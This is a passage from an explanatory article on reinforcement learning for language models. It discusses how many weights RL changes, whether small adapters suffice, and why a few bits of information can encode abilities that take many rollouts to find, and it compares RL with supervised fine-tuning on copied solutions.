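Accuracy doesn't rise steadily as more weights change, either. *Sparsity Curse* tracked models with 1 and 4 billion weights through training with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. The share of changed weights rose gradually, while accuracy went up and down. The same study lists three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL on mathematics, in which about 14%, 23% and 53% of the weights changed. Such a wide range within one subject suggests that the training recipe strongly affects how many weights change.

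More training can also narrow a model's abilities, as in the Omni-MATH run, where pass@256 fell between steps 150 and 450. Yue and colleagues did not measure the model's weights, but if the weights kept changing over those steps, the extra change came with this decline.

Adapter size would be a better test. Two results hint that harder tasks need larger adapters. TinyLoRA recovered less of the gain on harder tests than on GSM8K, and a rank-8 adapter fell short of full training on Kazakov and Javat's logic puzzles. Poor tuning could explain both results.

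It is unclear how the size of an update relates to the amount of new ability, because the weight measurements come from models that nobody tested for a specific new skill. The question is also open for the strongest models. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in analysis that had been open since 1991, but developers have not published how much reinforcement learning contributed to such results or how large the updates were.

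### Few bits to specify, many rollouts to find

A small update can probably hold a new ability in some cases, because a short description can determine a result that takes an enormous amount of work to find. For example, the rules of chess are short and determine which moves are best, but working out those moves takes an enormous amount of computation.

In the earlier example of a problem that a model solves once in a million attempts, a success identifies about 20 bits. If every attempt has a numbered random seed, a receiver with the same model could regenerate the answer immediately from just the number of the successful attempt. But finding that number takes about a million rollouts on average, nearly a fifth of the rollouts in DeepSeek's run.

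Easier problems can shorten the search without changing the number of bits. Suppose the solution depends on two unusual choices, each of which the model makes once in 1,000 attempts. If some easier problems need only the first choice and others only the second, the model will find each after about 1,000 attempts. Once training has made both choices common, the model can solve the full problem. Finding the choices separately takes about 2,000 attempts instead of a million, plus those needed to reinforce each choice, and the two choices still amount to 10 + 10 = 20 bits. This is probably how the grammar model came to solve problems that it had never solved in 1,024 attempts.

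After a model solves a problem by luck, a single update may leave it almost as unlikely to succeed again, and the answer may be useless on other problems. To gain a skill, the model must learn a choice that helps on many problems, such as composing functions. The 25 text functions can form 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, chains of five. A model that already knows the functions needs only one short rule to handle every chain: work from the inside out and pass each result to the next function.

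Once RL has found good solutions, other methods can copy them. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning, where its average score rose from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem scored lower, but SFT on about 138,000 solutions, as many as GRPO had sampled, did as well as GRPO or better. About 98,000 of these solutions had wrong final answers but may still have contained useful steps. In the best mixture, 90% of the solutions came from a model that RL had already trained.

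That result also makes it harder to interpret the comparisons in which RL beats rejection fine-tuning, because some of RL's advantage may come from seeing more solutions. Hou and colleagues think larger SFT sets helped because they included more of the rare solution methods. But much of the search for those methods had happened during RL, so copying them afterwards doesn't show that SFT would have found them.

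The argument for small updates applies only when the model already knows the skills being combined. The 25 functions follow no common rule, so each needs its own description, and the first stage used 116,000 examples to teach them. If the argument is right, a very small adapter should be able to learn to chain the functions but not the functions themselves. Running both stages of that experiment with adapters of different sizes would test this.
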